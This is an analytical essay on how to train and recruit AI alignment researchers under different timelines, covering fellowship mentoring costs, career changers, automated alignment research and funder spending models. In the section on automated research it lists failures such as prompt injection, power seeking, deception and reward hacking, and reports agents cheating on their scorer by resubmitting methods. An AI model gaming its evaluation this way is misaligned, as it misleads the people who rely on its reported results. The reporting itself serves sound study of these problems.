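| No change | 8 |
| Trainees' work offsets half the cost | 6.6 |
| First new seniors emerge after 2 years | 5.2 |
| First new seniors emerge after 8 years | 13.1 |
| Half would have become senior at the same time anyway | 10.5 |
| 80% would have become senior at the same time anyway | 17.1 |
| All would have become senior anyway, but two years later | 10 |
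| All would have become senior anyway, but one year later | Never |

If training takes twice as long, a fellowship needs about five more years to produce as much mentoring time as it used. Halving the number of additional senior researchers it produces adds only two and a half years. But that number depends on the share of fellows who would have become senior anyway, which is much less certain than training time. Training probably takes between two and eight years for most people, while the share could be almost anything. The share is therefore the assumption that matters most, and fellowships haven't measured it.

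In the last row of the table, mentoring makes everyone senior one year sooner, so the field never has more than 20 extra senior researchers at a time. They do 20 senior-years of work a year, which only replaces the work the mentors give up each year, so the field stays 90 senior-years behind. If trainees' work makes up for half of the mentors' lost work, the field catches up in year 9. This is a problem for a program whose main aim is speed, unless its fellows would have taken up just as much of alignment researchers' time on the slower route.

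A fellow who is already 90% of the way to being a senior researcher will get there sooner, but is also more likely to have got there without the fellowship. If timelines are long, someone with unusual ability from outside the field may be a better choice, even if they take two years longer to train.

The example also assumes that new senior researchers don't mentor anyone. If they too spend 20% of their time mentoring and are equally good at it, the point at which the added research makes up for the research lost to mentoring is delayed until about year 8.6. By year 15 the field has about 320 new seniors instead of 220, but it has still done slightly less research in total than if the new seniors hadn't mentored, because more time has gone to mentoring. With these numbers, training people to train others increases total research only if transformative AI takes more than 15 years to arrive.

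### What fellowships deliver after 3 and 15 years

If transformative AI came after 3 years, the mentors in the example would have given up 60 senior-years of research, a fifth of what they could have done, and no trainee would have become a senior researcher. The trainees' own work might have made up for half of the lost research.

A real fellowship could do better, because MATS picks people who are nearly ready. Someone who started in January 2027 and took a six-month extension could have worked in the field for about two years by January 2030. If a class of 120 did as well as earlier ones, about 96 would be working on AI safety and about 12 would have founded organisations or teams, though some of them would have done so anyway. At Kidd's price, the class would cost about $4.9 million.

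After 15 years, the new researchers in the example would have contributed 1,210 senior-years, 910 more than the 300 spent mentoring them. If 80% of them would have become senior anyway, only 242 of those senior-years would be due to mentoring, and the field would still be 58 short of recovering the time it spent.

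## Recruiting experienced people from other fields

Fellowships take up senior researchers' time for years before they produce new senior researchers, so recruiting people who are already senior in other fields looks attractive. A physics professor or a research director at a drug company has already spent a decade or more learning to run research, and may only need to learn about alignment. If so, training them would take months instead of years.

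Experienced recruits could make up for much lower ability by becoming useful sooner. Suppose transformative AI, until it arrives, has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median of 3 years from now. A recruit who becomes useful after six months would then need only 28% of the eventual yearly output of an equally expensive student who takes six years, to do as much expected good. With a median of 15 years, the recruit would need 78%.

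But established people usually cost more. If the recruit costs twice as much, those thresholds become 56% and 155%. So an expensive recruit who loses some ability in the move could be worth the money if transformative AI is close but not worth it if it is far off.

### What an experienced researcher brings

Some skills should transfer to alignment research almost unchanged. Someone who has run a laboratory knows how to split a project among five people, notice when one of them is stuck and stop an experiment that isn't producing anything useful. This ability to supervise is what alignment organisations most lack. An experimental scientist is also used to asking whether a result could be due to chance or a badly chosen comparison.

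Research taste is less likely to transfer, because it depends on knowing what others have tried and what AI developers could use. A biologist might design a good experiment to answer a question that doesn't matter to any developer. Newcomers also know less about current AI models, but this may be less of a handicap than it seems, because models change so quickly that people already in the field have to keep relearning them too.

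How well judgement transfers also depends on whether the new field has any evidence to judge. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in an interview with Filan (2023) that a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments, so that something outside the researcher can show when they are wrong. In his view, alignment had neither for decades, so he stayed away. Language models then made experiments possible. If he is right, good scientists from other fields have been able to contribute much more since about 2022.

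### How much a change of direction costs

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) provides the broadest evidence on changing fields. It uses millions of papers and patents to measure how far researchers moved from their earlier work and how much impact the new work had. The further they moved, the less impact the new work tended to have. This pivot penalty appears in almost every field and has grown over the past five decades.

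The penalty can apply even in a young field, where there is less to catch up on and nobody has a long head start. Hill and colleagues also found it among researchers who moved into work on COVID-19, which nobody had studied before 2020. Virologists and epidemiologists still had an advantage, because they had spent years on similar problems. Machine-learning researchers are probably in a similar position in alignment. The penalty has also grown over time, which is a warning for alignment, because a newcomer in 2026 has far more alignment research to read than one in 2016 did.

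But the penalty is a poor guide to whether someone should move. Citations partly reflect how well known an author is to the new audience. A funder who cares about alignment also gains nothing from a physicist's highly cited physics papers. That funder needs to know whether the physicist would do better alignment research than whoever else the money could support, who may be a beginner.

The penalty also describes only people who moved. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) asked how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction at all. He studied NIH competitions that set aside funds for a narrow topic, and compared each topic with the earlier publications of scientists who might have applied. This let him estimate how much extra money made up for a topic being less familiar.

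Myers (2019), summarizing his study in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%. Changes of that size are common in his data, but the NIH's usual grants are much smaller than $4 million. An abstract of an earlier version of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a change of one standard deviation would take four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

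One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Their closest next project might be a dengue vaccine trial in the same species. A trial of a vaccine against an immunodeficiency virus, still in rhesus monkeys, is about one standard deviation further away. Myers estimates that they would want four times as much expected grant money to choose it over the dengue trial.

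Familiarity with a competition's topic also had a much stronger effect than money on who applied. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Bigger prizes did attract more applicants.

These prices probably don't apply to alignment. If they did, recruiting scientists would be prohibitively expensive. Part of the cost in biomedicine is equipment, and a single piece can cost over $100,000, but a mathematician can start on alignment with a laptop. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these competitions to fill gaps in their portfolio, so the topics may be ones that scientists particularly want to avoid, whereas alignment has become fashionable.

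More importantly, Myers estimated what an ordinary scientist would want, but a small field can recruit the few who need the least persuading. The Alignment Project had far more applicants than it funded, though some of them probably proposed something close to their existing work and added an alignment motive in the introduction. A funder can get plenty of such work for a modest sum, and some of it may be useful, but that is different from persuading a good scientist to spend a decade on the problem.

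Myers's finding that the change is temporary is harder to dismiss. He compared winners with scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had a worse chance of funding because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but Myers reports that both effects faded after four to five years.

A temporary change would be enough if transformative AI came within that time. If it came later, a funder would have to keep paying or find people who wanted to stay anyway. Myers also points out that funders almost never pay scientists just to change direction, because they expect research from the start. A year's salary for reading, visiting alignment groups and trying small projects might let someone make a larger change of field than a grant that requires papers in the first year.

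In the published abstract, however, Myers suggests that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which he thinks may more than make up for the extra cost.

### Aaronson's move to OpenAI

Aaronson's move is unusually well documented because he wrote about it at the start, in the middle and more than a year after he left OpenAI. He had studied AI for a year or two as a graduate student around 2000, then spent two decades on quantum computing. In *OpenAI!*, he writes that readers of his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. He answered that, more than money, he would need a technical question, even a small one, that someone might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle.

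Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the reply and wrote to Aaronson. In June 2022 Aaronson took a year's leave from the university, later extended to two, and kept 30% of his time for his quantum computing centre and his students. His condition matches Myers's results well, since he cared more about how close the work was to his earlier research than about pay. He didn't plan to learn to program neural networks. He described the job as the same kind of theory he had always done, applied to a new subject, so in terms of the pivot penalty his move was perhaps smaller than it sounds.

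Aaronson produced his best-known result within about five months, before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. It is a way to watermark text from a language model. A model writes by giving each possible next word (or part of a word) a probability and then picking one at random. Aaronson's scheme makes the pick with a function that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the text is just as good, but someone with the key can detect a statistical pattern showing that the model wrote it.

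Functions like this are standard in cryptography, so Aaronson was using tools he already had. In a talk about his projects that month, he still called himself "an admitted newcomer" (Aaronson, 2022).

This is a success as measured by lead time, but the result has had limited practical effect. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the text of a talk he gave in October 2025, Aaronson says that OpenAI never used the watermark, partly because it feared customers would leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind adopted something very similar but lets few people use the detector. Anyone can also remove the watermark by asking for the text in French and translating it back. Some alignment researchers told Aaronson that they cared about preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone, not about catching students who cheat.

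Aaronson replies that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether developers can mark an AI so that its output is always recognisable. Other theorists, including a former undergraduate of his, have taken up that question, and he says their insights go well beyond his own. A clear problem can apparently attract people without anyone hiring them. Posing one may be among the more valuable things an established researcher can contribute, though it is hard to credit to a particular salary or grant.

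Watermarking wasn't on the list of possible projects that Aaronson published when he started. OpenAI's alignment team most wanted his help with a different problem, which was how humans could check a superhuman AI. The team hoped to find an answer in famous theorems about how a weak verifier can check a powerful prover's claims. But those theorems only apply to claims already stated in mathematical terms, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will do what I want" that way. In 2025 Aaronson still hoped to make progress on this but had none to report.

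Aaronson described finding good problems as his central difficulty in alignment. More than three years after he began, he said he still had no systematic answer to what theorists could do for the field, only a collection of examples where theory had helped or might. His technical ability was useful almost immediately, but his taste in alignment problems developed much more slowly, even with two years at OpenAI. He was a well-known researcher whom OpenAI had sought out, so an average recruit would probably find it harder to develop that taste.

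Aaronson kept working on alignment, but not full-time. Both of the people who had recruited him resigned in the months before his leave was due to end, and OpenAI split up his team. In *Openness on OpenAI*, he wrote that avoiding the subject for 15 years now seemed like a huge mistake, but that he expected to remain mainly an academic. He has since received a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving to build a group on theory and alignment in Texas, alongside his work on quantum computing. Established researchers have an old field to go back to, and may reasonably prefer to work in both.

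### A move made during a doctorate

Paul Christiano also started in quantum computing but took a different route. As an undergraduate at MIT, he did a course project with Aaronson that became a joint paper on quantum money. He then did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part time on AI safety, and afterwards left the field for alignment. He helped start OpenAI's safety group and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment.

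Aaronson joined OpenAI to apply complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, to AI safety. His former student Christiano was already working on this, and Aaronson gives him much of the credit for bringing ideas from complexity theory into the field. One example is the proposal that two AIs debate a question so that a less capable human can judge who is right.

Christiano wasn't an established scientist when he began, so his case is weak evidence about recruiting professors. But it suggests that moving gradually has advantages. He could develop taste in alignment while still training in a field with clear standards, and he never had to stop being productive in one field to start in the other. His lead time is hard to define, though, because he didn't move on a single date.

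These two cases can't show how often such moves succeed. People who try alignment for a year and then return to their old field have little reason to write about it, so the published accounts probably overrepresent those who stayed. The senior economists and physicists whom the Alignment Project funded should eventually be a better sample, if someone also follows up with those who leave.

### Machine-learning researchers and mathematicians

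A recruit's previous field probably matters more if transformative AI is close. Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, with researchers trying things on models and seeing what works. A machine-learning researcher already knows how to do that. Given a good question, they could have a first experiment running within weeks and might need only a few months to understand why the question matters.

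Mathematicians are used to problems that are already precisely stated, so they have to wait for someone to turn a worry about AI into one. Aaronson observed that problems that still need formalising are everywhere, while those with only a conjecture left to prove or disprove are much rarer. Hiring fifty mathematicians would achieve little if the field had only ten problems of the second kind.

Christiano gave one of the better examples. He considered neural networks that have at least one positive output whatever the input. A random network would almost never have this property. He conjectured that when a network does have it, there is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly and that distinguishes the network from a random one. If that's false, some networks may behave in remarkable ways for reasons that no interpretability researcher could find.

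Aaronson doubts the conjecture. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, worked out for which random networks the question makes sense, though they haven't settled the conjecture itself. In some networks, nearly every input gives the same output, which makes the question uninteresting. They showed that in networks exponentially wider than they are deep, the outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated if and only if the function each neuron computes averages zero over normally distributed inputs. This is a modest step, but one established theorist and one undergraduate made it, working on a question someone else had posed.

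That division of labour looks promising. Aaronson has asked alignment researchers to send problems to his group, which he calls a kind of consulting shop for theory. ARC offers ten-week visits to people with strong mathematical backgrounds and aims to hire those who fit well, so both sides can try working together without anyone resigning from a university. Both approaches still take time from experienced alignment researchers, but posing a problem once may take less time than supervising a beginner every week.

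The main reason to recruit mathematicians is that empirical methods might stop working on AI much more capable than today's, as Aaronson fears. Nobody can test a method on a superintelligence in advance, so a theorem that covered one would be extremely valuable, but such theorems may take a long time or never come. With a median timeline of 3 years, it seems better to recruit machine-learning researchers and perhaps a few theorists for problems that are ready. With a median of 15 years, there is a good case for recruiting many more mathematicians, along with people who can write the problems down.

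No study seems to have followed recruits from both fields, so this comparison is based on what the work requires. Machine-learning researchers may also have habits that suit alignment badly. Someone who has spent ten years improving benchmark scores might be slow to ask whether a model scores well only because it recognises the test. A cautious statistician or an experimental psychologist could be better at that, even if they needed an engineer to run the experiment.

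### Experienced professionals who couldn't get in

Famous employers or professors helped the people in these examples enter the field, but most experienced people have to apply for jobs. In 2026, interviewers studying hiring in AI safety spoke to 18 professionals who were seriously trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, and some had more than 30. Thirteen of them described this as the most complicated career change they had attempted.

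Many of them weren't researchers. They came from technology, law, government, consulting, healthcare, communications and other fields, and many wanted jobs in operations, policy or management. Their experiences show how the field treats people whose backgrounds it isn't used to judging, but they are weak evidence about whether a chemist can learn to choose alignment problems.

One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine candidates didn't know which qualifications or achievements employers valued, and three organisations admitted they had difficulty judging credentials from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to screen for a candidate's values but really tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the candidate had attended, when a good lawyer would have had no reason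 to attend any.

For seven of the professionals, continuing to try no longer seemed sustainable. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs, and several had families to support. Three had received a career-transition grant or a paid fellowship. Five had started building something of their own instead, which might turn out well, though one interviewee worried about ending up with many disconnected projects.

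Employers had reasons to be careful. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. Another found that candidates with impressive operational records did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Even so, one hiring manager said that about 20 applicants in each round looked ready to advance immediately. Turning away the other 19 makes sense for an organisation that needs one person, but probably not for a field whose members say it is short of experienced people.

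The interviewers found most of the professionals through an earlier article about hiring problems, so people who were having trouble were more likely to come forward. They also didn't separate those who had succeeded from those still trying. The interviews therefore help identify obstacles but can't show what proportion of experienced applicants succeed.

In an earlier round of interviews, several people on the hiring side thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most operational jobs within weeks. A reader who had run a regional AI safety group doubted this and thought it would take a lot of individual mentoring. Even if a few weeks is enough, hiring and training together would take most of a year, because the hiring process takes eight months. Employers cause some of that delay, and they could shorten it with a paid trial or a quicker decision much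 more easily than anyone can shorten a doctorate.

Like research managers, experienced operations staff could free some of a research lead's time for supervision by taking over budgets, recruitment and office leases. They wouldn't need research taste for this, so it is perhaps the quickest way for people from other professions to help.

### What recruits deliver after 3 and 15 years

If transformative AI had come in June 2025, three years after Aaronson joined OpenAI, he would have contributed a watermarking method that one company had adopted in a similar form and some well-defined problems for other theorists, but no way to check a superhuman AI.

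If transformative AI came in 2037, 15 years after he started, his students might matter more than his own results. A doctoral student who joined his group in autumn 2026 and took the US median of 5.6 years would finish in 2032, with about five years to work before it arrived. How many such students there are depends on funding beyond his three-year grant.

Suppose a more ordinary recruit, already senior in another field, produces nothing useful for six months, then half as much as a senior alignment researcher for two years while developing research taste, and as much as one after that. After three years, they would have contributed the equivalent of 1.5 years of a senior alignment researcher's work, while a doctoral student who started at the same time would be about halfway through. If the three years included eight months of hiring, the total would fall to about 0.9 years.

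By year 15, the same recruit would have contributed 13.5 senior-years (ignoring the hiring delay) if they stayed in alignment, but only 2.5 if they returned to their old field after four years, as Myers's results suggest many might. A student who became senior after six years and stayed would have contributed 9, so about 59% of recruits would have to stay for recruits to average as much. Some students leave too, which lowers the percentage required. Still, a funder with a long timeline should care a lot about whether a recruit wants to remain in alignment, while this matters little to one who expects transformative AI within three years.

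## What automated alignment research does to the value of training people

The estimates so far assume that human researchers stay useful until transformative AI arrives. AI that can replace senior alignment researchers would probably come earlier, and anyone still in training would then finish too late to help. The value of training someone therefore depends on when that AI arrives. If someone's median is 15 years for transformative AI but 5 years for AI that replaces senior researchers, a six-year route has to be 2.1 times as good as a half-year one to justify the extra time, rather than the 1.3 times implied by the 15-year median.

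In 2026, two experiments tested how close automated alignment research is. Both gave research to *agents*, AI models that work through long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser and a code editor. Both mainly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but their conclusions were nearly opposite.

### Ten problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents look for training methods that would fix ten faults in small language models. (They first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which claims rather more.)

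| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request because of a trick in the wording |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what it knows to be false |
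| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the survey and the results so far, chose a method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the other four to build on. Before each run, another AI model read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.

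Each method was scored on how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one it closed. For example, a method that raised the share of honest answers from 60% to 90% would have closed three-quarters of the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and the overall score was zero if any test showed no improvement. A method also failed if it clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

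According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had not seen. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method hoping for a luckier score.

For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They averaged 2.5 years of work in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

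Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't test their ideas and then improve them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. The researchers might have fixed this after a single trial run. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Anthropic sees evidence for a division of labour in which agents find promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues add that people would choose or build the tests.

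A less publicised result is more worrying for people in training. In 30 further runs, the agents started from one researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. This suggests that a few years' experience adds little when there is already a good way to score results on the problem. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, since all the agents had read research by humans, and many of the 28 researchers were probably not yet senior.

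Chen did this research during a short fellowship, the Anthropic Fellows Program, and it is some of the best evidence that agents can do the work that fellows often do.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data differ from the data it was built for. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and separate computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

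They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, and their initial hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a direction after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

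The agents dropped good questions too soon and kept working on poor ones, much like someone with no research taste. A repeat of one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same way.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Some of the core team already thought runaway self-improvement was unlikely to come soon, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the study. Stronger models may do better, but the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited that model's ability to do AI research.

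Still, the results are consistent with each other. The same model did well when it could check each idea against a score and badly when it had to judge each idea's quality itself.

Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that their next AI is aligned. Someone who could find such errors would be extremely valuable, even if agents did all the other work.

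### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 15 months after December 2026. According to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave that date in autumn 2025, along with a goal of matching a research intern by September 2026. That month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal by its own measurements. By an intern, it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

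Fortune (2026) describes the 2028 system as able to set its own research questions. OpenAI also says it wants the system to work under human supervision, so meeting the target might not remove the need for senior researchers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update with the same main title, reports that between March and October, agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast progress, but staff may have changed which tasks they delegated, and a research project takes far longer than eight hours.

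The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind the company's latest models. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing research directions, though one of them wasn't at all sure this would last.

A company's target is weak evidence about when something will happen, but a target of March 2028 is close enough to affect training decisions now. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 and takes a six-month extension would finish about five months before that date. A doctoral student who starts in autumn 2027 would be only about six months into the program by then.

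### If junior work disappears

People usually learn alignment research by doing the kind of work that AI agents are getting good at. For example, Gleave advised doctoral students to spend their first year or two carrying out other people's ideas.

The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. These were only impressions, but Anthropic's hiring has also shifted away from juniors. According to Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*, which summarises a company report, juniors' share of new technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. Total technical hiring rose, but it would have had to triple to keep the number of juniors hired the same. About a third of managers of machine-learning teams said they were hiring less because of AI.

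Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because the "returns on intuition" had grown (The Decoder, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). Juniors who do get hired may also learn less from their colleagues, because some Anthropic staff reported fewer opportunities for mentoring now that people take their questions to Claude first.

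If transformative AI is close, the loss of junior work favours recruiting experienced people. Over a longer period it favours doctorates and fellowships. A graduate who hopes to become a lead after eight years at a company needs someone to employ them for the first three, and employers mostly pay for output, whereas universities and funders pay for doctoral and fellowship places in order to train people.

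An employer has little reason to solve this alone, since the juniors it trains can leave for a competitor. A funder who wants senior researchers in the 2030s might therefore have to pay for junior jobs as well as fellowships. Universities partly share the problem, because a student can hand every experiment to an agent and graduate with several papers but little judgement.

### Whether AI can shorten the apprenticeship

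Research taste takes years to acquire partly because each project takes so long, and AI agents could shorten projects. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that testing experimental tools at OpenAI now takes a day instead of several. If coding and running experiments take up 60% of a six-month project, and agents make that part five times as fast, the project would take a little over three months. A trainee could then finish nearly eight projects, instead of four, in two years.

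If that shortened six years of training to four, the advantage the training needed over a half-year route would fall from 3.6 times to 2.2 times with a median timeline of 3 years, and from 1.3 times to 1.2 times with a median of 15 years. Faster learning therefore matters most when timelines are short. It probably favours fellowships and jobs over doctorates, because a university may not award the degree sooner even if the student is ready to lead sooner.

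The evidence that people learn faster is weaker than the evidence that employers want fewer juniors. Newmoney's *AI και εργασία* describes a survey of 500 executives at mid-sized British and Irish companies, 45% of whom said they used AI to help juniors work better and faster. But a junior who produces more this way may be learning less. An executive at another company expected juniors to start supervising work much earlier because they would be overseeing agents. That would be more useful practice for a future senior researcher.

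AI might also do some of the mentoring. The AI reviewers used by Kirgis and colleagues found many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but listed the most serious ones among minor complaints. A trainee could use such reviews to catch mistakes, but would still need a mentor to learn which ones were fatal. It's unclear whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper, because neither of the agents' papers was good.

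Agents seem able to answer simpler questions. OpenAI says that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where other teams help them fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding its sessions. If mentors spent less time on broken code, they could take on more trainees or spend longer discussing research choices. But some people at Anthropic experienced a similar change as a loss of contact with colleagues, so the time saved doesn't necessarily go into teaching.

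### More output from people who can judge results

MATS's interviewees said that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed code badly and tell it what to change, while juniors often accept the code and leave someone else to rewrite it. Most of the technical organisations interviewed also expected people who create new research agendas to become more valuable within two years.

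OpenAI's staff survey gives a rough idea of how much coding agents add. The median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the agents for three months. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate relies on what employees said they would trade, which may be quite different from what they would actually lose.

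Using agents also takes a lot of money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, or about $580,000 over 240 working days. Few alignment nonprofits have probably budgeted for that. Paying for agents could be one of the quickest ways to get more from existing senior researchers, provided they have work that agents can do. Researchers at Anthropic evidently have such work, since Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them.

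If automated research raises the output of people with good judgement, the case for hiring experienced researchers and training fellows who are almost senior gets stronger. The case for a six-year apprenticeship gets stronger only if human judgement is still as valuable when the apprenticeship ends.

Automated alignment research also means that senior researchers give up more immediate research when they mentor, because they could spend that time directing agents. In the earlier mentoring example, the new researchers' work made up for the time spent mentoring them in year 8. If agents permanently doubled every senior researcher's output, this would still happen in year 8, because the research lost to mentoring and the research gained from it would both double. If judgement lost its value before year 8, the field would never recover the time.

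### What training delivers after 3 and 15 years

Suppose the hypothetical engineer, doctoral student and experienced recruit all start in December 2026, OpenAI meets its target in March 2028, and transformative AI arrives in December 2029. By March 2028, the engineer would have produced 0.75 of their 2.5 units of research, the student 0.25 of their 1.2, and the recruit would have contributed about 0.4 of their 1.5 senior-years. If agents then made human researchers useless, none of the three would add anything more. If agents instead doubled the recruit's output from then on, the recruit would contribute 2.6 senior-years in total. The value of training over the next three years therefore depends heavily on how useful human judgement remains after the first 15 months.

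It would be odd to expect AI that can do all alignment research in 2028 but transformative AI only in 2041. If transformative AI takes 15 years, that will probably be because AI agents did poorly at open-ended work or governments held them back. In either case, people who can judge research will probably have stayed useful.

Suppose that after year 5, agents halve the value of everyone's research except a lead's. The engineer would produce 9.5 units over 15 years if they never became a lead. The student would produce 3.2 during the doctorate and would need to average only 0.7 a year as a lead to catch up, compared with 1.2 without agents. If judgement also became worthless after year 5, the engineer would be ahead by 4.5 units to 2.8.

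The possible gain from a doctorate is therefore larger than the possible loss. If a year of a lead's work were worth two units, the doctorate would be the better choice as long as judgement had more than about a 13% chance of keeping its value. This assumes that the student becomes a lead and the engineer doesn't. The engineer's chances of becoming one depend on whether employers still give people time to learn.

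## When funders should spend if people cannot be trained quickly

A funder that can't find enough trainees or mentors can invest its money and spend it later. Two models of how fast a funder worried about AI should spend give widely different rates, and neither includes the years it takes to train a researcher.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) describes a hypothetical funder who controls all the money committed to reducing AI risk, which it puts at about $4 billion. The funder chooses how much to spend each year to maximize the chance that AGI goes well.

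Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. The early rate is high because it includes money from new donors as well as investment returns.

Spending adds to one of two stocks. *Research* includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. *Influence* is control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or through policy. With Cook and Corlouer's preferred inputs, research changes each year by

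(spending on research)^0.3 − 0.03 × (existing research)

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling spending produces only 23% more new research. The second term accounts for old findings becoming less relevant. Influence follows a similar equation, but doubling spending produces only 15% more new influence, and half of any influence is gone in about 2.8 years. Influence also gets more expensive as other groups compete for developers' attention.

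The two stocks, R and I, determine how prepared the world is:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ sets how much research matters relative to influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Cook and Corlouer chose a ρ of 0.3, so research can only partly make up for missing influence.

The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given time is then

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

In the model, the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A little more preparedness hardly helps far below S₀, helps a great deal around S₀, and adds little far above it, where success is already nearly certain. A funder with little money may therefore do best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. The model's overall score rises from 0.32 to 0.67 with ten times the money, and falls to 0.09 with a tenth of the original amount.

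That score is the chance of success averaged over all possible arrival dates, weighted by likelihood. It also falls by 2% for each year of waiting, mainly because some other catastrophe could make the work pointless. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest score, though it doesn't always find the best one.

### The best rates of spending

The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The difficulty levels differ mainly in the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

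| Difficulty (chance of success in 2022) | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium (10%) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard (4%) | 35% | 6% or 8% | 5%, 6.5% or 9% |

Cook and Corlouer give several figures for the last two hard cases in their text, and their appendix charts the results without stating the averages, so it doesn't show which figure is right. The rate for hard problems is clearly much lower when AGI is far off, but the exact percentage isn't reliable.

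These dates were 8, 18 and 28 years away in 2022, so a funder using the table today should choose a column by the number of years left rather than the calendar year. A funder with a median of 2034 should now use the first column, and the table doesn't cover a median of 3 years.

The best schedule sometimes improves only slightly on a simple one. For medium difficulty and a 2030 median, it scores 39% higher than spending 4% a year forever, which was more than funders were spending. For hard problems and a 2050 median, it scores less than 2% higher. Even the 35% rate gains only 12%, presumably because money does less good when the problem is that hard.

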